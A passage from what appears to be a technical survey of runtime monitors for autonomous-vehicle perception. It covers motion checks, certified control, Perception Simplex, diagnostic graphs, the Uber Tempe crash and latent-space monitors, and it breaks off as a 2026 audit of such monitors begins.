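Buerkle and colleagues took the correct list of objects from the CARLA simulator, added errors and counted how many the monitor flagged. The two scenes were a residential street with pedestrians crossing at random and an urban junction with pedestrians and vehicles. The motion checks detected brief speed errors above about 2 m/s, as the formula predicts. In one setting, the checks detected more than 95 percent of brief position errors above 0.4 metres.

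Lasting errors were much harder to find. If the environment model reports a car as 5 m/s too fast in every frame, the error adds no acceleration, so only comparing positions can reveal it. Over one update of 0.05 to 0.1 seconds, the predicted position overshoots by 0.25 to 0.5 metres, which is close to the margins of error. The monitor reliably caught lasting speed errors only above 6 m/s. Buerkle and colleagues had aimed to catch errors of 3 m/s, roughly the difference between a standing pedestrian and a moving one. Comparing positions half a second apart should help, since an error of 3 m/s then amounts to 1.5 metres.

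The motion checks can't detect a lasting position error. If the environment model places a stationary vehicle 10 metres too far away in every frame, the vehicle stays still and its track satisfies every limit. Buerkle and colleagues rely on the comparison with lidar data to detect this error. Making the random errors more frequent also lowered the detection rate of the motion checks, because an object that is wrong in most frames has a fairly consistent history.

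The false-alarm rate of the motion checks stayed below 5 in 1,000. If that rate is per object per frame, a scene with 30 objects and ten frames a second could still produce more than one false alarm a second. This could be acceptable if the planner only left a slightly larger gap to one object in response, but not if it braked at every alarm. The checks need little computing power. For about 30 objects, they took 5 milliseconds on a desktop processor and 13 on a small processor of a kind suited to safety-certified hardware.

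Because the errors were artificial, these results measure the monitor's sensitivity to errors of a chosen size, but not how often a real detector makes such errors.

### Finding missed cars without labels

In *Failing to Learn*, Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2017) used disappearance as a clue to the mistakes of real detectors. They wanted to find missed cars in a test fleet's recordings without paying people to label the images.

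A tracker follows each detected car from image to image by its appearance, so it can often keep following a car when the detector no longer finds it. If no detection overlaps the tracked box by at least 50 percent, the software records a possible miss. The software also compares detections from a pair of stereo cameras. It shifts the boxes from the right image into the left one, using the offset between the two views, and records any box without a match.

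Many of these candidates are false, because trackers drift and produce duplicate boxes. A random forest classifier therefore evaluates each candidate using its position, size and confidence and the boxes around it. The length of the track mattered little. Ramanagopal and colleagues trained the classifier on 12 sequences from a computer game and tested it on 92 others and on KITTI, with three detectors.

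With RRC, the most accurate of the three detectors, accepting every candidate from tracking gave an average precision of 0.87 on KITTI, so when a good detector and a tracker disagree, the detector has usually missed something. The classifier raised the score to 0.94. With SSD, the weakest detector, it raised the score from 0.65 to 0.87.

The 0.94 measures how well the classifier separates real misses from false candidates. It isn't the share of all missed cars that the method found, because a missed car that never became a candidate doesn't enter the calculation. For RRC on KITTI, candidates from tracking led to 1,335 predicted misses and candidates from stereo led to 1,509, but only 493 were the same, so each source overlooked roughly two thirds of the predicted misses from the other.

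Ramanagopal and colleagues also plotted the predicted misses on a map. At several junctions in Oxford the detector failed about twice as often as at others that looked similar, so a developer can use the map to choose where to test next. The software took about 5 milliseconds per frame, fast enough that it could also run while driving. It checked only for missed objects, partly because test drivers notice false detections when the car brakes for no reason.

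### A confidence rule for nearby pedestrians

Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested FAME, a monitor for use while driving. An engineer writes a rule in Signal Temporal Logic, a notation for how numbers such as distance and confidence may change over time, and a program translates the rule into a small monitor. In their experiment, the rule required the detector to report each pedestrian within 30 metres in a cone ahead of the car, with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90 percent of frames, for as long as the pedestrian remained there.

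The detector was YOLOv4, running on simulated camera images from CARLA. In 100 ordinary scenarios, the monitor raised no false alarms. In another 100, Yang and Wang added rain, fog, glare and obstacles that partly hid the pedestrians. The detector broke the requirement in 31 of these without any sign of an error, and the monitor caught 29 of them (93.5 percent).

In one of those runs, the car turned a corner into low sun, and glare saturated the camera for about 1.5 seconds. During that time the detector missed a pedestrian for 12 frames in a row, though the camera had a clear view of her before and afterwards. The monitor raised an alarm because a tracked pedestrian had vanished at close range without leaving the cone. This permanence test requires a track. The confidence rule alone could not have caught the error, because it applies only to objects that the detector has classified as pedestrians,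 and the detector classified none during the glare.

The two failures that the monitor missed had the same cause. The detector had confidently labelled the pedestrian as a different object, such as a statue, and no rule covered that. Yang and Wang propose a new rule that the detector must not label a true pedestrian as a statue. A simulator can check this rule, but a car can't, because the rule refers to the ground truth. For use on the road, an engineer could add a rule that an object tracked as a pedestrian must not later be labelled a statue, but this would work only if the detector had labelled the pedestrian correctly at first.

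These percentages come from few runs. The monitor detected 29 of 31 cases, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 79 to 99 percent for the detection rate. It raised no false alarms in 100 runs, but the true rate could still be up to about 3 percent, since $0.97^{100}\approx0.05$; Yang and Wang's two-sided interval extends to 3.6 percent. At 3 percent, the car would react to a false alarm about once in every 33 such drives. Yang and Wang also give no false-alarm count for the 69 difficult runs in which the detector met the requirement, although one would expect this kind of monitor to go wrong in rain and glare.

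### How the Uber software lost the pedestrian's history

In the Tempe crash of March 18, 2018, the software discarded the pedestrian's track history for a reason unrelated to visibility. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed this from the car's data in accident report HAR-19/03 (2019).

The test car, a modified Volvo, was travelling at about 20 m/s at night. The pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left, away from any crosswalk. The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and a typical goal for its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a lane, that goal was normally to follow the lane. But whenever the software changed an object's class, it ignored the previous positions and treated the object as new. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, objects of the class "other" had no goal. The software assumed that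 they would stay still, and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other in turn | Stays still, or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
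| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The lane widths in the report and her position at first detection imply that she walked about 9.5 metres in 5.6 seconds, or roughly 1.7 m/s. If her pace was steady, a tracker that ignored her class and extended her path in a straight line would have placed her in front of the car. At 4.2 seconds before impact, when the lidar had followed her for a second, the car was still about 80 metres away. It needed about 52 metres to stop, assuming half a second's delay and the software's normal limits on braking and how quickly it could build up. It had that much room until roughly 2.6 seconds before impact.

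The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, only braking harder than its limit of 7 m/s² could have prevented the collision. Uber had programmed the car to suppress braking for one second in such cases, to avoid violent reactions to false alarms. The human operator was looking down. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the pedestrian at about 63 km/h. The software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

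The constraint on disappearance would have exposed the error. At 4.2 seconds, an "other" object vanished in the middle of an open, lit road and a vehicle appeared in the same place. A checker could treat this as one object disappearing in plain view and another appearing from nowhere, or as a single object changing class. Either would have justified an alarm three seconds before the software recognised the emergency. Comparing predicted and later positions would also have worked over a long enough interval. Between 5.2 and 4.2 seconds, the pedestrian moved about 1.7 metres while the software predicted that she would stay still. With a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, $d^2$ is 11.6, above the 99 percent limit. In a tenth of a second she moved only 17 centimetres, which gives a $d^2$ of about 0.1, far below the limit.

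Keeping her history might not have been enough to save her. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, her classification had stayed the same long enough for the software to use some of her previous positions, but it still predicted that she would follow the left lane. The NTSB also attributes the wrong predictions to the software never classifying her as a pedestrian and to a design that did not consider people crossing outside crosswalks. A limit on sideways motion would have addressed this part of the error, because a car can't travel sideways across a lane.

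After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's previous positions when its class changes, and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber ran the new version on the sensor data from the crash and reported that it classified the pedestrian correctly at 88 metres and began to brake more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Uber's test doesn't show how much keeping the previous positions contributed, because the new version also contained other changes.

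An alarm at every change of class would have produced false alarms, because labels can flicker for harmless objects too. Uber had introduced the one-second suppression because its software raised false emergencies. A more practical checker would keep an object's track when its class changes and raise an alarm only if the object's actual motion leads into the car's path.

### Objects that never had a track

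A late detection is evidence of an earlier miss, but it may come too late to prevent a collision. If the detector first reports a pedestrian 10 metres ahead on an open road, then by the rule about appearances it must have missed her earlier. At 15 m/s, the car reaches her in 0.7 seconds. Ramanagopal and colleagues give the example of a car pulling out of a driveway. If the detector finds it ten frames late, the collision may already have happened.

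They also state that their method can't find an object that the detector never detects. If the detector misses a pedestrian in every frame, she has no track, so the tracker makes no prediction about her and can't notice that she is missing, even if the lidar has returned dozens of points from her coat. In *Certified Perception for Autonomous Cars*, Guajardo, Bryan and colleagues point out a similar gap in monitors that look for unreasonable scenes, such as a mailbox crossing the street. These monitors don't notice when an object is wrongly left out.

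## Checking the environment model against independent evidence

A second program can find a pedestrian who was never tracked if it works from the lidar points instead of the detector's list of objects. It is hard to keep that program from becoming another perception module, as difficult to verify as the one it checks. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) sets three requirements for a runtime monitor: it must be simple enough to verify, not interfere when the road is clear, and act early enough to prevent a collision. The paper argues that a monitor with its own perception software can't meet all three, because telling snowflakes from a motorcycle takes complicated software.

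### Certified control

Under certified control, the main system has to supply evidence that its plan is safe, and the monitor only checks that evidence:

1. The main system proposes an action, such as continuing at the current speed.
2. It selects lidar points to show that the path is clear, leaving out any that it attributes to snowflakes.
3. It sends the action and the points to the monitor as a certificate. The lidar has signed each point cryptographically, so the main system can't invent or alter one.
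4. The monitor checks the certificate. If a check fails, it blocks the action or substitutes a safer one, such as braking.

This works because a lidar point shows more than the position of a surface. The pulse reached the surface and came back, so nothing solid stood in between. The monitor projects the points onto an upright rectangle across the lane at the car's stopping distance and makes three checks:

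- Distance: every point is at least the stopping distance away.
- Spread: the points reach both sides of the rectangle, its top and its bottom.
- Density: neighbouring points in a row, and neighbouring rows, are no farther apart than a set limit.

Suppose the car needs 45 metres to stop and the network has missed a pedestrian 20 metres ahead. If the certificate includes her points, the distance check fails. If it omits them, the density check fails because there is a person-sized gap. In both cases, the monitor rejects the certificate without having to recognise a pedestrian.

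The proof uses the fact that if neighbouring points on a line are at most $\delta$ apart and the points span the lane, any stretch of the lane longer than $\delta$ contains at least one of them. An obstacle wider and taller than the gaps must therefore block at least one beam in the certificate. If the obstacle were closer than the stopping distance, that beam's point would be too, and the distance check would have failed. Jackson and colleagues proved the fact about points by hand and checked it with Z3, an automatic theorem prover, for 3 to 99 points. They also proved by hand that the monitor's code performs the checks as specified.

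The height limit they state appears slightly too small, however. They add the permitted spacing between rows to the permitted deviation of a point from its row, for example 20 and 5 centimetres, and conclude that the certificate rules out anything over 25 centimetres tall. But the points of one row may all lie 5 centimetres too high and those of the row below 5 centimetres too low, which leaves a 30-centimetre gap that an object 28 centimetres tall fits inside. Counting the deviation twice corrects the limit. The Z3 check could not reveal the mistake because it covered only the statement about a single line.

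The monitor has 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the software that prepares the certificate. Two general-purpose libraries account for all but 98 of those lines, so the ratio depends heavily on whether one counts the libraries. However, this software only filtered snow and contained no neural network, and a real perception module would be far larger.

Jackson and colleagues tried the monitor on a one-tenth-scale model car. With falling confetti as simulated snow, the monitor accepted the certificate when there was enough room ahead. They then made the filter wrongly delete plastic cables that represented fallen branches, and the monitor rejected the certificate because of the holes this left. These were demonstrations, and the successes and failures were not counted. The lidar didn't sign its points, but in a separate timing test, signing and verifying 100 points with a shared secret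 took 1.4 milliseconds.

Even with a correct proof, the certificate covers less than the whole lane, because the beams from the lidar to the rectangle form a pyramid. If the lane is 3.5 metres wide and the rectangle is 45 metres ahead, the pyramid is only about 80 centimetres wide 10 metres ahead of the lidar. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a van at that distance, a metre to one side of the lidar, is outside it. An engineer could require further certificates with closer rectangles.

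An open road can also leave the main system without evidence. If the lidar is 2 metres above the road, a beam that passes through the rectangle at a height of 1.5 metres reaches flat ground only after 180 metres. A lidar with a 100-metre range gets no return from that beam, and a missing return doesn't prove the path is clear. Lowering the top of the rectangle to 1.1 metres would solve this problem and still cover a standing adult.

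The lane's position needs its own evidence, so Jackson and colleagues designed a certificate that contains a camera image and the proposed lane lines. The monitor checks that the lines are parallel, are a standard lane width apart (12 feet on US freeways), and match bright edges in the image. They have not formally verified this monitor. It also relies on brightness thresholds that the main system chooses, so a fault in that system can affect the check.

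### Perception Simplex

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the second program its own detector, one simple enough to analyse. It combines Apollo's learned perception with Depth Clustering, an older algorithm that finds obstacles from the geometry of lidar points. The design follows the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, well-understood controller takes over when a complex one starts to fail.

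The simple detector doesn't have to classify objects, since the car must avoid a solid object whatever it is. The detector is allowed to report an object as closer than it is, but it must not report one as much farther away. The safety layer compares the obstacles this detector finds with the objects Apollo reports. It brakes if an obstacle is missing from Apollo's list and could collide with the car before the car can stop.

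Depth Clustering goes through each column of lidar points from the bottom up and calculates the slope from each point to the next. It assumes the lowest point is on the road. On flat ground the slope stays near zero. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees, the algorithm classifies the upper point and everything above it as an obstacle.

This rule always detects an upright obstacle that two beams hit. Let the line from the last road point to the lower hit have slope $\alpha$. The line between the two hits is vertical, so the slope changes by $\alpha$ and then by $90^\circ-\alpha$. One of these changes must be at least 45 degrees, well above the threshold. Bansal and colleagues use this result, the beam angles and the lidar's height to calculate how tall an obstacle must be for guaranteed detection at each distance. For the main lidar in Waymo's public dataset, that height is under half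 a metre throughout its 75-metre range.

The guarantee holds only if every beam that hits something solid within range produces a return. The obstacle must be wide enough to catch a beam, which means about 18 centimetres at 75 metres, and its surface must rise more steeply than the 10-degree threshold. At least one beam must also reach the road in front of it. Using typical values for how air absorbs light, Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze divides the range by 10 and dense fog by 100, which would reduce 75 metres to 7.5 metres and 75 centimetres respectively. They leave accurate measurement of the current range to other software, so in fog the guarantee depends on a program that recognises poor visibility. NHTSA is investigating a Tesla system that has this task.

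The detection distance determines a safe speed. If the car can brake at $a$, the delay is $L$ and the distance available for stopping is $D$, the highest safe speed is

$$v_{\text{safe}}=\sqrt{(aL)^2+2aD}-aL.$$

This is the usual stopping-distance formula solved for speed. In the simulation, an obstacle 75 centimetres tall gave a limit of 17.71 m/s (64 km/h), with a stopping distance of about 21 metres. The theorem covers obstacles that are stationary or moving away from the car, but not a pedestrian who walks into the car's path.

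The limit also assumes a delay of only 10 milliseconds. Bansal and colleagues measured about 8 milliseconds on average for the safety layer, but up to 38 for detection and 10 for the comparison and override, which add up to 48. A 48-millisecond delay lowers the limit to 17.4 m/s, and the half-second delay in this report's earlier braking examples lowers it to 14.4 m/s (52 km/h).

In the main experiment, the simulated car approached a stationary vehicle at 5 to 40 m/s from 10 to 100 metres away, while the software deleted that vehicle from Apollo's output. The roughly 2,400 runs included comparison runs with Apollo alone and with immediate braking. Below the speed limit, the safety layer achieved the same results as immediate braking, but only three of the eight tested speeds were below the limit. At higher speeds, the car had more collisions with the safety layer than with immediate braking.

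Bansal and colleagues also tested the simple detector on real recordings of 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's dataset. Of 7,565 labelled objects on a possible collision course, the automatic comparison counted 7,402 as detected and 163 as possible misses. After inspecting the 163 by eye, they attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to a vehicle that the detector had split into several boxes, which left no misses. Even if every object were an independent trial, zero misses in 7,565 would be compatible with a miss rate of up to about 0.04 percent. The real uncertainty is larger because the same objects appear in many successive frames.

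### False braking, low objects and dark coats

Critics of simple checkers point out that a lidar return doesn't show whether an object is dangerous. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a paper bag and a rock of the same size leave the same gap in a certificate. Braking hard for a bag on a motorway could cause a rear-end collision.

They reply that the main system can use any software to discard harmless returns, because the monitor doesn't rely on that software being correct. This works well for snow, since enough beams pass between the flakes to show that the road behind is clear, but it doesn't work for the bag, because no beam passes through it. To drive over the bag, the main system would need another kind of evidence, perhaps from a camera, and interpreting it would probably require another neural network.

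Bansal and colleagues reduce false braking by ignoring obstacles that Apollo has also found or that the car won't hit. But the safety layer still brakes if Apollo correctly leaves the bag off its list. In one published drive, brief false detections hardly reduced the car's speed, but the car started at only 1 m/s. In some of the fast simulation runs, false detections made the car brake early, which helped it avoid the vehicle ahead. The test on Waymo's recordings counted misses but not false detections, so it doesn't show how often this car would brake unnecessarily in traffic.

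The opposite complaint is that simple checkers overlook low or dark objects. A person lying in the road may be less than 30 centimetres high, well below the 75 centimetres assumed for the simulated speed limit. Both groups of designers reply that such limits are known in advance. An engineer can lower the speed or buy a lidar with more beams and calculate the effect, which nobody can do for a learned detector. This argument is strong for height but weaker for reflectivity, because whether a black coat returns enough light depends on the fabric and can't be calculated from the geometry.

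Perception Simplex stops the car only when it has evidence of an obstacle. If the beams that hit such a coat produce no returns, its Depth Clustering algorithm has no points from which to detect one, and the car drives on. Certified control requires evidence of a clear path before it lets the car continue, so the hole left by the missing returns makes the car brake. Certified control is therefore safer when the lidar loses data, but it also causes more unnecessary stops.

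### Diagnostic graphs

When two sources disagree, comparing each with a third may show which is wrong. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2021) adapts a method for finding faulty processors in a computer, which engineers have studied since the 1960s. The perception modules and the comparisons between them form a diagnostic graph, and a program looks for the smallest set of faults that explains the comparison results.

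Suppose a camera, a lidar and a radar each have their own detector, and a pedestrian is in view of all three.

| What happens | Camera and lidar | Camera and radar | Lidar and radar | Smallest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All detect her | Agree | Agree | Agree | No fault |
| The camera detector misses her | Disagree | Disagree | Agree | Camera fault (correct) |
| The camera and lidar detectors miss her | Agree | Disagree | Disagree | Radar fault (wrong) |
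| All miss her | Agree | Agree | Agree | No fault (wrong) |

Three modules are enough to identify one faulty module but not two. In general, if the only evidence is how modules judge one another, identifying up to $k$ faulty modules among $n$ requires

$$n\ge 2k+1.$$

With four modules and two faults, two object lists may contain the pedestrian and two may not, and comparing them doesn't show which pair is right. With five modules, the three correct ones outnumber the two faulty ones. Each module must also be tested by at least $k$ others, and the tests must connect the modules well enough. The guarantee applies only when there are at most $k$ faults. If three of five modules miss the pedestrian, the method may label the two correct modules as faulty.

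Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, tested the idea on Apollo in a simulator. They compared the outputs of the camera, lidar and radar detectors and the fusion module in all six pairs. They ran three tests on each pair, 18 in total, checking for a difference in the number of objects, a difference of at least 2.5 metres in an object's position, and a difference in an object's class. Comparing the number of objects is a crude test because two detectors can miss different objects and still report the same number. For example, if the lidar detector misses a pedestrian and the camera detector misses a cyclist, the software may match the lidar detector's cyclist with the camera detector's pedestrian and report a position or class error.

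The number of faults the graph can identify depends on how reliable the tests are. Antonante and colleagues counted individual failure modes, such as a missed object in the camera's output, rather than whole modules. If a test always fails when anything it covers is wrong, the graph can identify up to five simultaneous failures. If a test may pass when everything it covers is wrong, as when two detectors miss the same object, the graph can identify up to three. If a test may pass whenever anything it covers is wrong, the graph is not guaranteed to identify any failures.

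Real tests also raise false alarms, so the researchers trained a probabilistic version to estimate which faults best explain the results. It judged 93.3 percent of the failure modes correctly (96.7 percent for outputs and 83.0 percent for modules). This was only slightly better than a simple rule that always blamed the less reliable sensor, which reached 92.4 percent overall. Accuracy also overstates how well a method finds faults when most failure modes are inactive most of the time. The probabilistic version found only about 67 percent of the active faults, and about 85 percent of the faults it reported were real.

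Raising an alarm after any failed test correctly indicated whether anything was wrong in 89 percent of cases, compared with 77 percent for the probabilistic version, which sometimes treats a failed test as a false alarm. The probabilistic version is therefore more useful for working out which sensor to distrust than for deciding when to slow down.

In another scenario, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected it but the camera-based detector didn't, so the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car needed only about 1.4 seconds to stop. A little later, the deer left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's. The lidar and camera detectors both missed it, so their lists agreed and the monitor reported no fault until the deer was back in the radar's view. A permanence rule like those in the previous section could have kept the alarm active, because an animal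 the radar had just detected couldn't have vanished.

### Model-centred assurance

A checker can also compare the environment model directly with sensor data. In the architecture that Jha, Rushby and Shankar propose, software uses the current model to predict what the sensors should report next. If the new data differ slightly from the prediction, the software makes a small correction to the model. A large difference, or surprise, may come from a faulty sensor, a wrong interpretation or a real change, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. Other software then has to find the cause and repair the model.

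Suppose the environment model shows a van with an empty road beside it, but a pedestrian is on that road. The lidar beams that pass the van should reach a house wall 60 metres away, but a dozen return from 20 metres. The 40-metre difference shows that something is missing from the model. The innovation test described earlier can't catch this error because it needs both a detection and a track, and the pedestrian has neither.

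Whether the check reveals the miss depends on what the software predicts. If it predicts the detector's boxes instead of the lidar distances, it predicts no box beside the van and the detector reports none, so the miss produces no mismatch. Predicting lidar distances is mostly geometry, but predicting a camera image requires a model of light, surfaces and clothing. An engineer would probably have to train that model, and it can be wrong too.

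Jha and colleagues argue for this architecture but do not prove a theorem about it. They reason that conventional monitors can ensure that actions are safe if the environment model is right, so assurance should concentrate on the model. Small prediction errors are good evidence that the model is right about the parts of the scene the sensors can observe, but not about a pedestrian completely hidden behind the van, because she changes none of the readings. A cloud of exhaust can cause the same prediction errors as a person, so the false-braking problem remains.

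### Causes that defeat both channels

The value of a second channel depends on how often both channels miss the same object. Suppose each misses one object in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both miss the same object once in a million:

$$0.001\times0.001=0.000001.$$

Now suppose that 5 percent of each channel's misses have a cause that always defeats both. Out of a million objects, each channel misses 1,000, of which 50 are shared. The other 950 coincide by chance about 0.9 times. Writing $p$ for the miss rate and $\beta$ for the shared fraction, the joint rate is

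$$\beta p+\big((1-\beta)p\big)^2=0.00005+0.0000009\approx 0.000051.$$

That is about 51 in a million, or 51 times the rate for independent channels. The table shows the joint misses per million objects for other values, with a third channel that also fails from the same causes.

| Misses with a shared cause | Two channels | Three channels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 11 | 10 |
| 5% | 51 | 50 |
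| 20% | 201 | 200 |

When 5 percent of misses share a cause, adding a third channel barely helps, while halving that fraction almost halves the rate at which the channels miss the same object. Engineers can estimate the fraction from labelled recordings by collecting objects that one channel missed and counting how many the other missed too. Among 1,000 such objects, they should expect the other channel to have missed one if the channels are independent and about 51 if 5 percent of misses share a cause.

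Training data is a likely cause of errors that different networks share. If nobody in the dataset wears a bulky carnival costume, a camera network and a lidar network may both fail to recognise a person in one. Antonante and colleagues give the example of two classifiers that learn from similar data and assign the same wrong label, so comparing them cannot reveal the error. Automatic labelling makes shared errors more likely, because a camera network trained on a lidar system's labels can learn to miss the same objects. Depth Clustering avoids this source of error because it uses no training data.

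Weather can impair different kinds of sensor at the same time. Fog scatters both the light that a camera records and a lidar's laser pulses, so their errors are much less independent in fog than on a clear day. An engineer should therefore estimate the shared fraction separately for each condition in the ODD, since an average over mostly clear days will understate it for fog.

Calibration errors are harder to notice. If a knock turns a roof rack by one degree, the camera and lidar mounted on it turn together. Both then place a pedestrian 45 metres ahead almost 80 centimetres to one side, so their outputs still agree. A simple checker that reads the same calibration file as the main system will repeat any mistake in that file.

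Certified control and Perception Simplex, as tested, use the same lidar data as the software they check. They protect against mistakes in interpreting the data but rely on the sensor data being correct. Jackson and colleagues suggest giving the monitor its own sensor. The certificate would then contain coordinates for the monitor to check with that sensor, so the monitor still wouldn't need complex perception software.

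### Evidence from other vehicles and the roadside

A car's own sensors cannot detect a pedestrian completely hidden behind a van, but a camera on a lamp post or in an oncoming car may have a clear view of her. In collective perception, vehicles and roadside units broadcast lists of the objects they have detected. A car that receives a list can compare it with its own environment model.

The information is old when it arrives. If detection, waiting for the next message and transmission take 0.3 seconds in total, a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s has moved 45 centimetres and a car travelling at 15 m/s has moved 4.5 metres. A timestamp lets the receiver correct for this, provided the sender's and receiver's clocks are synchronised. If they differ by 0.1 seconds, the car's corrected position is still wrong by 1.5 metres.

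The receiver also has to convert positions from the sender's coordinates to its own. If the sending car's heading estimate is off by one degree, a pedestrian 40 metres from that car appears about 70 centimetres from her true position, possibly in the road instead of on the pavement. A checker with tight tolerances will treat her as a missed object, but loosening them may let it match her with someone else.

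A digital signature can show who sent a message and that nobody changed it on the way, but it doesn't show that a reported pedestrian exists. The sender's detector may have made a false detection, or someone may have tampered with the unit. If the car brakes for every remote report, one faulty roadside unit can stop all the traffic at a junction. But if the car waits until its own sensors confirm the report, it gets no earlier warning of pedestrians hidden from those sensors. A reasonable compromise is to slow down enough that the car could stop if the pedestrian appeared.

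Agreement between several senders is stronger evidence than a single report, but only if each sender observed the object itself. If one car copies an object from another's message into its own list, the receiver gets two reports of a single detection. Two cars with the same perception software may also make the same mistake, although their different viewpoints make this less likely.

A list without a pedestrian is much weaker evidence than a list with one, because the sender may also have been unable to see behind the van. To support a claim that the space is clear, the message would have to state which areas the sender observed. On many roads no equipped vehicle or roadside unit will be nearby, so the car has to be safe without their messages.

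## Monitors that read the network's outputs, confidence and internal states

When no other vehicle or roadside camera is in reach, a car can still look for signs of trouble in the detector itself. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, divide the indirect checks on a perception network into four kinds:

- Redundancy: compare the output with that of another sensor or program.
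- Domain knowledge: test the output against physics and other rules about the world.
- Temporal consistency: compare the output with earlier ones.
- Decision process: examine how the network arrived at the output, using its scores and latent representation.

The first three work equally well on a hand-built pipeline, while the last applies only to neural networks. Many monitors combine them. FAME, for instance, uses both confidence scores and a rule about pedestrians who vanish.

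A monitor of the network's decision process needs no second sensor and can raise an alarm after a single frame, which makes it attractive for a car with only cameras. Its weakness is that the numbers it reads come from the same image and the same weights as the error it is supposed to catch.

### Confidence scores and ensembles

The simplest monitor compares the detector's own score with a threshold, but this can fail badly. Cheng and colleagues gave 10,000 pictures of clothing to a network trained to recognise handwritten digits, and it classified about 4,000 of them as digits with scores of at least 0.95.

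A common remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the raw values by a constant $T$ greater than 1 before the softmax:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

With a temperature of $T=3$, raw values of 6, 1 and 0 for "car", "pedestrian" and "cyclist" give "car" a score of 0.76 instead of 0.99. At this temperature, rejecting every picture with a top score below 0.6 removed much of the clothing but few of the digits. Engineers calibrate a network by choosing $T$ using labelled data.

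Raw values of −4, −9 and −10 still get the same score as 6, 1 and 0, but a monitor that reads the raw values could distinguish them. If a detector scores each class separately, dividing by $T$ doesn't change the order of its detections. Every threshold on the new scores then corresponds to a threshold on the old ones, so the scores are easier to interpret but the monitor can't catch any more errors.

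An ensemble of several networks, trained from different random starting weights and run on the same image, can expose some missed objects. Suppose five networks give the pedestrian beside the van scores of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The average is 0.48, so software that averages the scores and applies a threshold of 0.5 drops her. A monitor that measures the spread of the scores can still raise an alarm, because three of the five networks scored her above the threshold.

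Running five networks takes five times the computation, and the monitor raises no alarm when all five miss the same object, which often happens if they were trained on the same data.

### Unfamiliar latent representations

A density model measures how closely the current latent representation resembles those from the training data. In the simplest version, an engineer records each unit's mean activation and standard deviation during training, and the monitor raises an alarm if any unit is more than three standard deviations from its mean.

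This overlooks how units vary together. Suppose two units each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. Values of 2 and −2 are unremarkable for each unit alone. The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account, with the same formula as the innovation test for tracks:

$$d^2=(h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)=\frac{2^2+2\times0.9\times2\times2+2^2}{1-0.9^2}=80$$

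Here $h$ is the latent representation, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are its mean and covariance in training. Values of 2 and 2 would give only 4.2.

Training data from motorways, car parks and night drives will rarely form a single cloud. A Gaussian mixture model describes it as a sum of several clouds with weights $\pi_k$, and the novelty score is the negative logarithm of the density at the current point:

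$$\text{novelty}(h)=-\log\sum_k \pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(h;\mu_k,\Sigma_k)$$

In 2018, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka proposed a different method, which stores every pattern of on and off units that a layer produces on the training data. While the vehicle is driving, the monitor raises an alarm if the current pattern differs from every stored one in more than a set number of units. If the stored patterns are 1100, 1101 and 0011, the new pattern 1010 differs from the nearest ones in two places, so the monitor raises an alarm if the limit is one but not if it is two. The monitor stores the patterns in a binary decision diagram, a compact data structure in which an exact look-up takes time proportional to the number of monitored units.

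All these methods detect unfamiliar inputs rather than wrong outputs. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, point out that a network can handle some unfamiliar data correctly and still make errors on familiar data. A network trained on city streets may never have had a label for dogs, so a dog in the road is unfamiliar and will get a wrong label. A truck painted an unusual shade of pink is also unfamiliar, but the detector may still find it. Even the best detectors make mistakes on test images drawn from the same source as their training data. Ferreira and colleagues therefore recommend judging monitors by how many wrong predictions they detect.

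Missed objects are a particular problem for density models. If the early layers of the network discard the faint outline of a pedestrian, the latent representation is close to that of an empty road. Empty roads are common in training, so the novelty score is low.

### Probes trained on past errors

Engineers can also train a monitor directly on the network's mistakes. They run the trained network on labelled data, mark the frames on which it did badly, and train a small second network, called a probe, to predict those marks from the first network's latent representation. The first network's weights stay fixed. Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub used this method in 2021 to flag frames on which an object detector's accuracy fell below a threshold.

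A probe can detect signs of error unrelated to novelty, but it learns only from labelled mistakes. If the labelled data includes no scenes with low sun, the probe has no examples of how low sun affects the detector.

Monitors can also predict events other than perception errors. RiskMonitor (2025) predicts collision risk from the internal states of two end-to-end planners. In 2020, Kuhn and colleagues had shown that a monitor using only the vehicle's motion and the number of detected objects could predict when a driving system would hand over control. This raises the question of whether internal states provide any information that a monitor couldn't get from outside.

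### An audit of latent monitors

Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested this in a September preprint, *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, by building monitors for two networks. They tested LaneSegNet, which maps nearby lanes from seven cameras, on the public dataset OpenLane-V2, and VAD, an end-to-end planner, on nuScenes.

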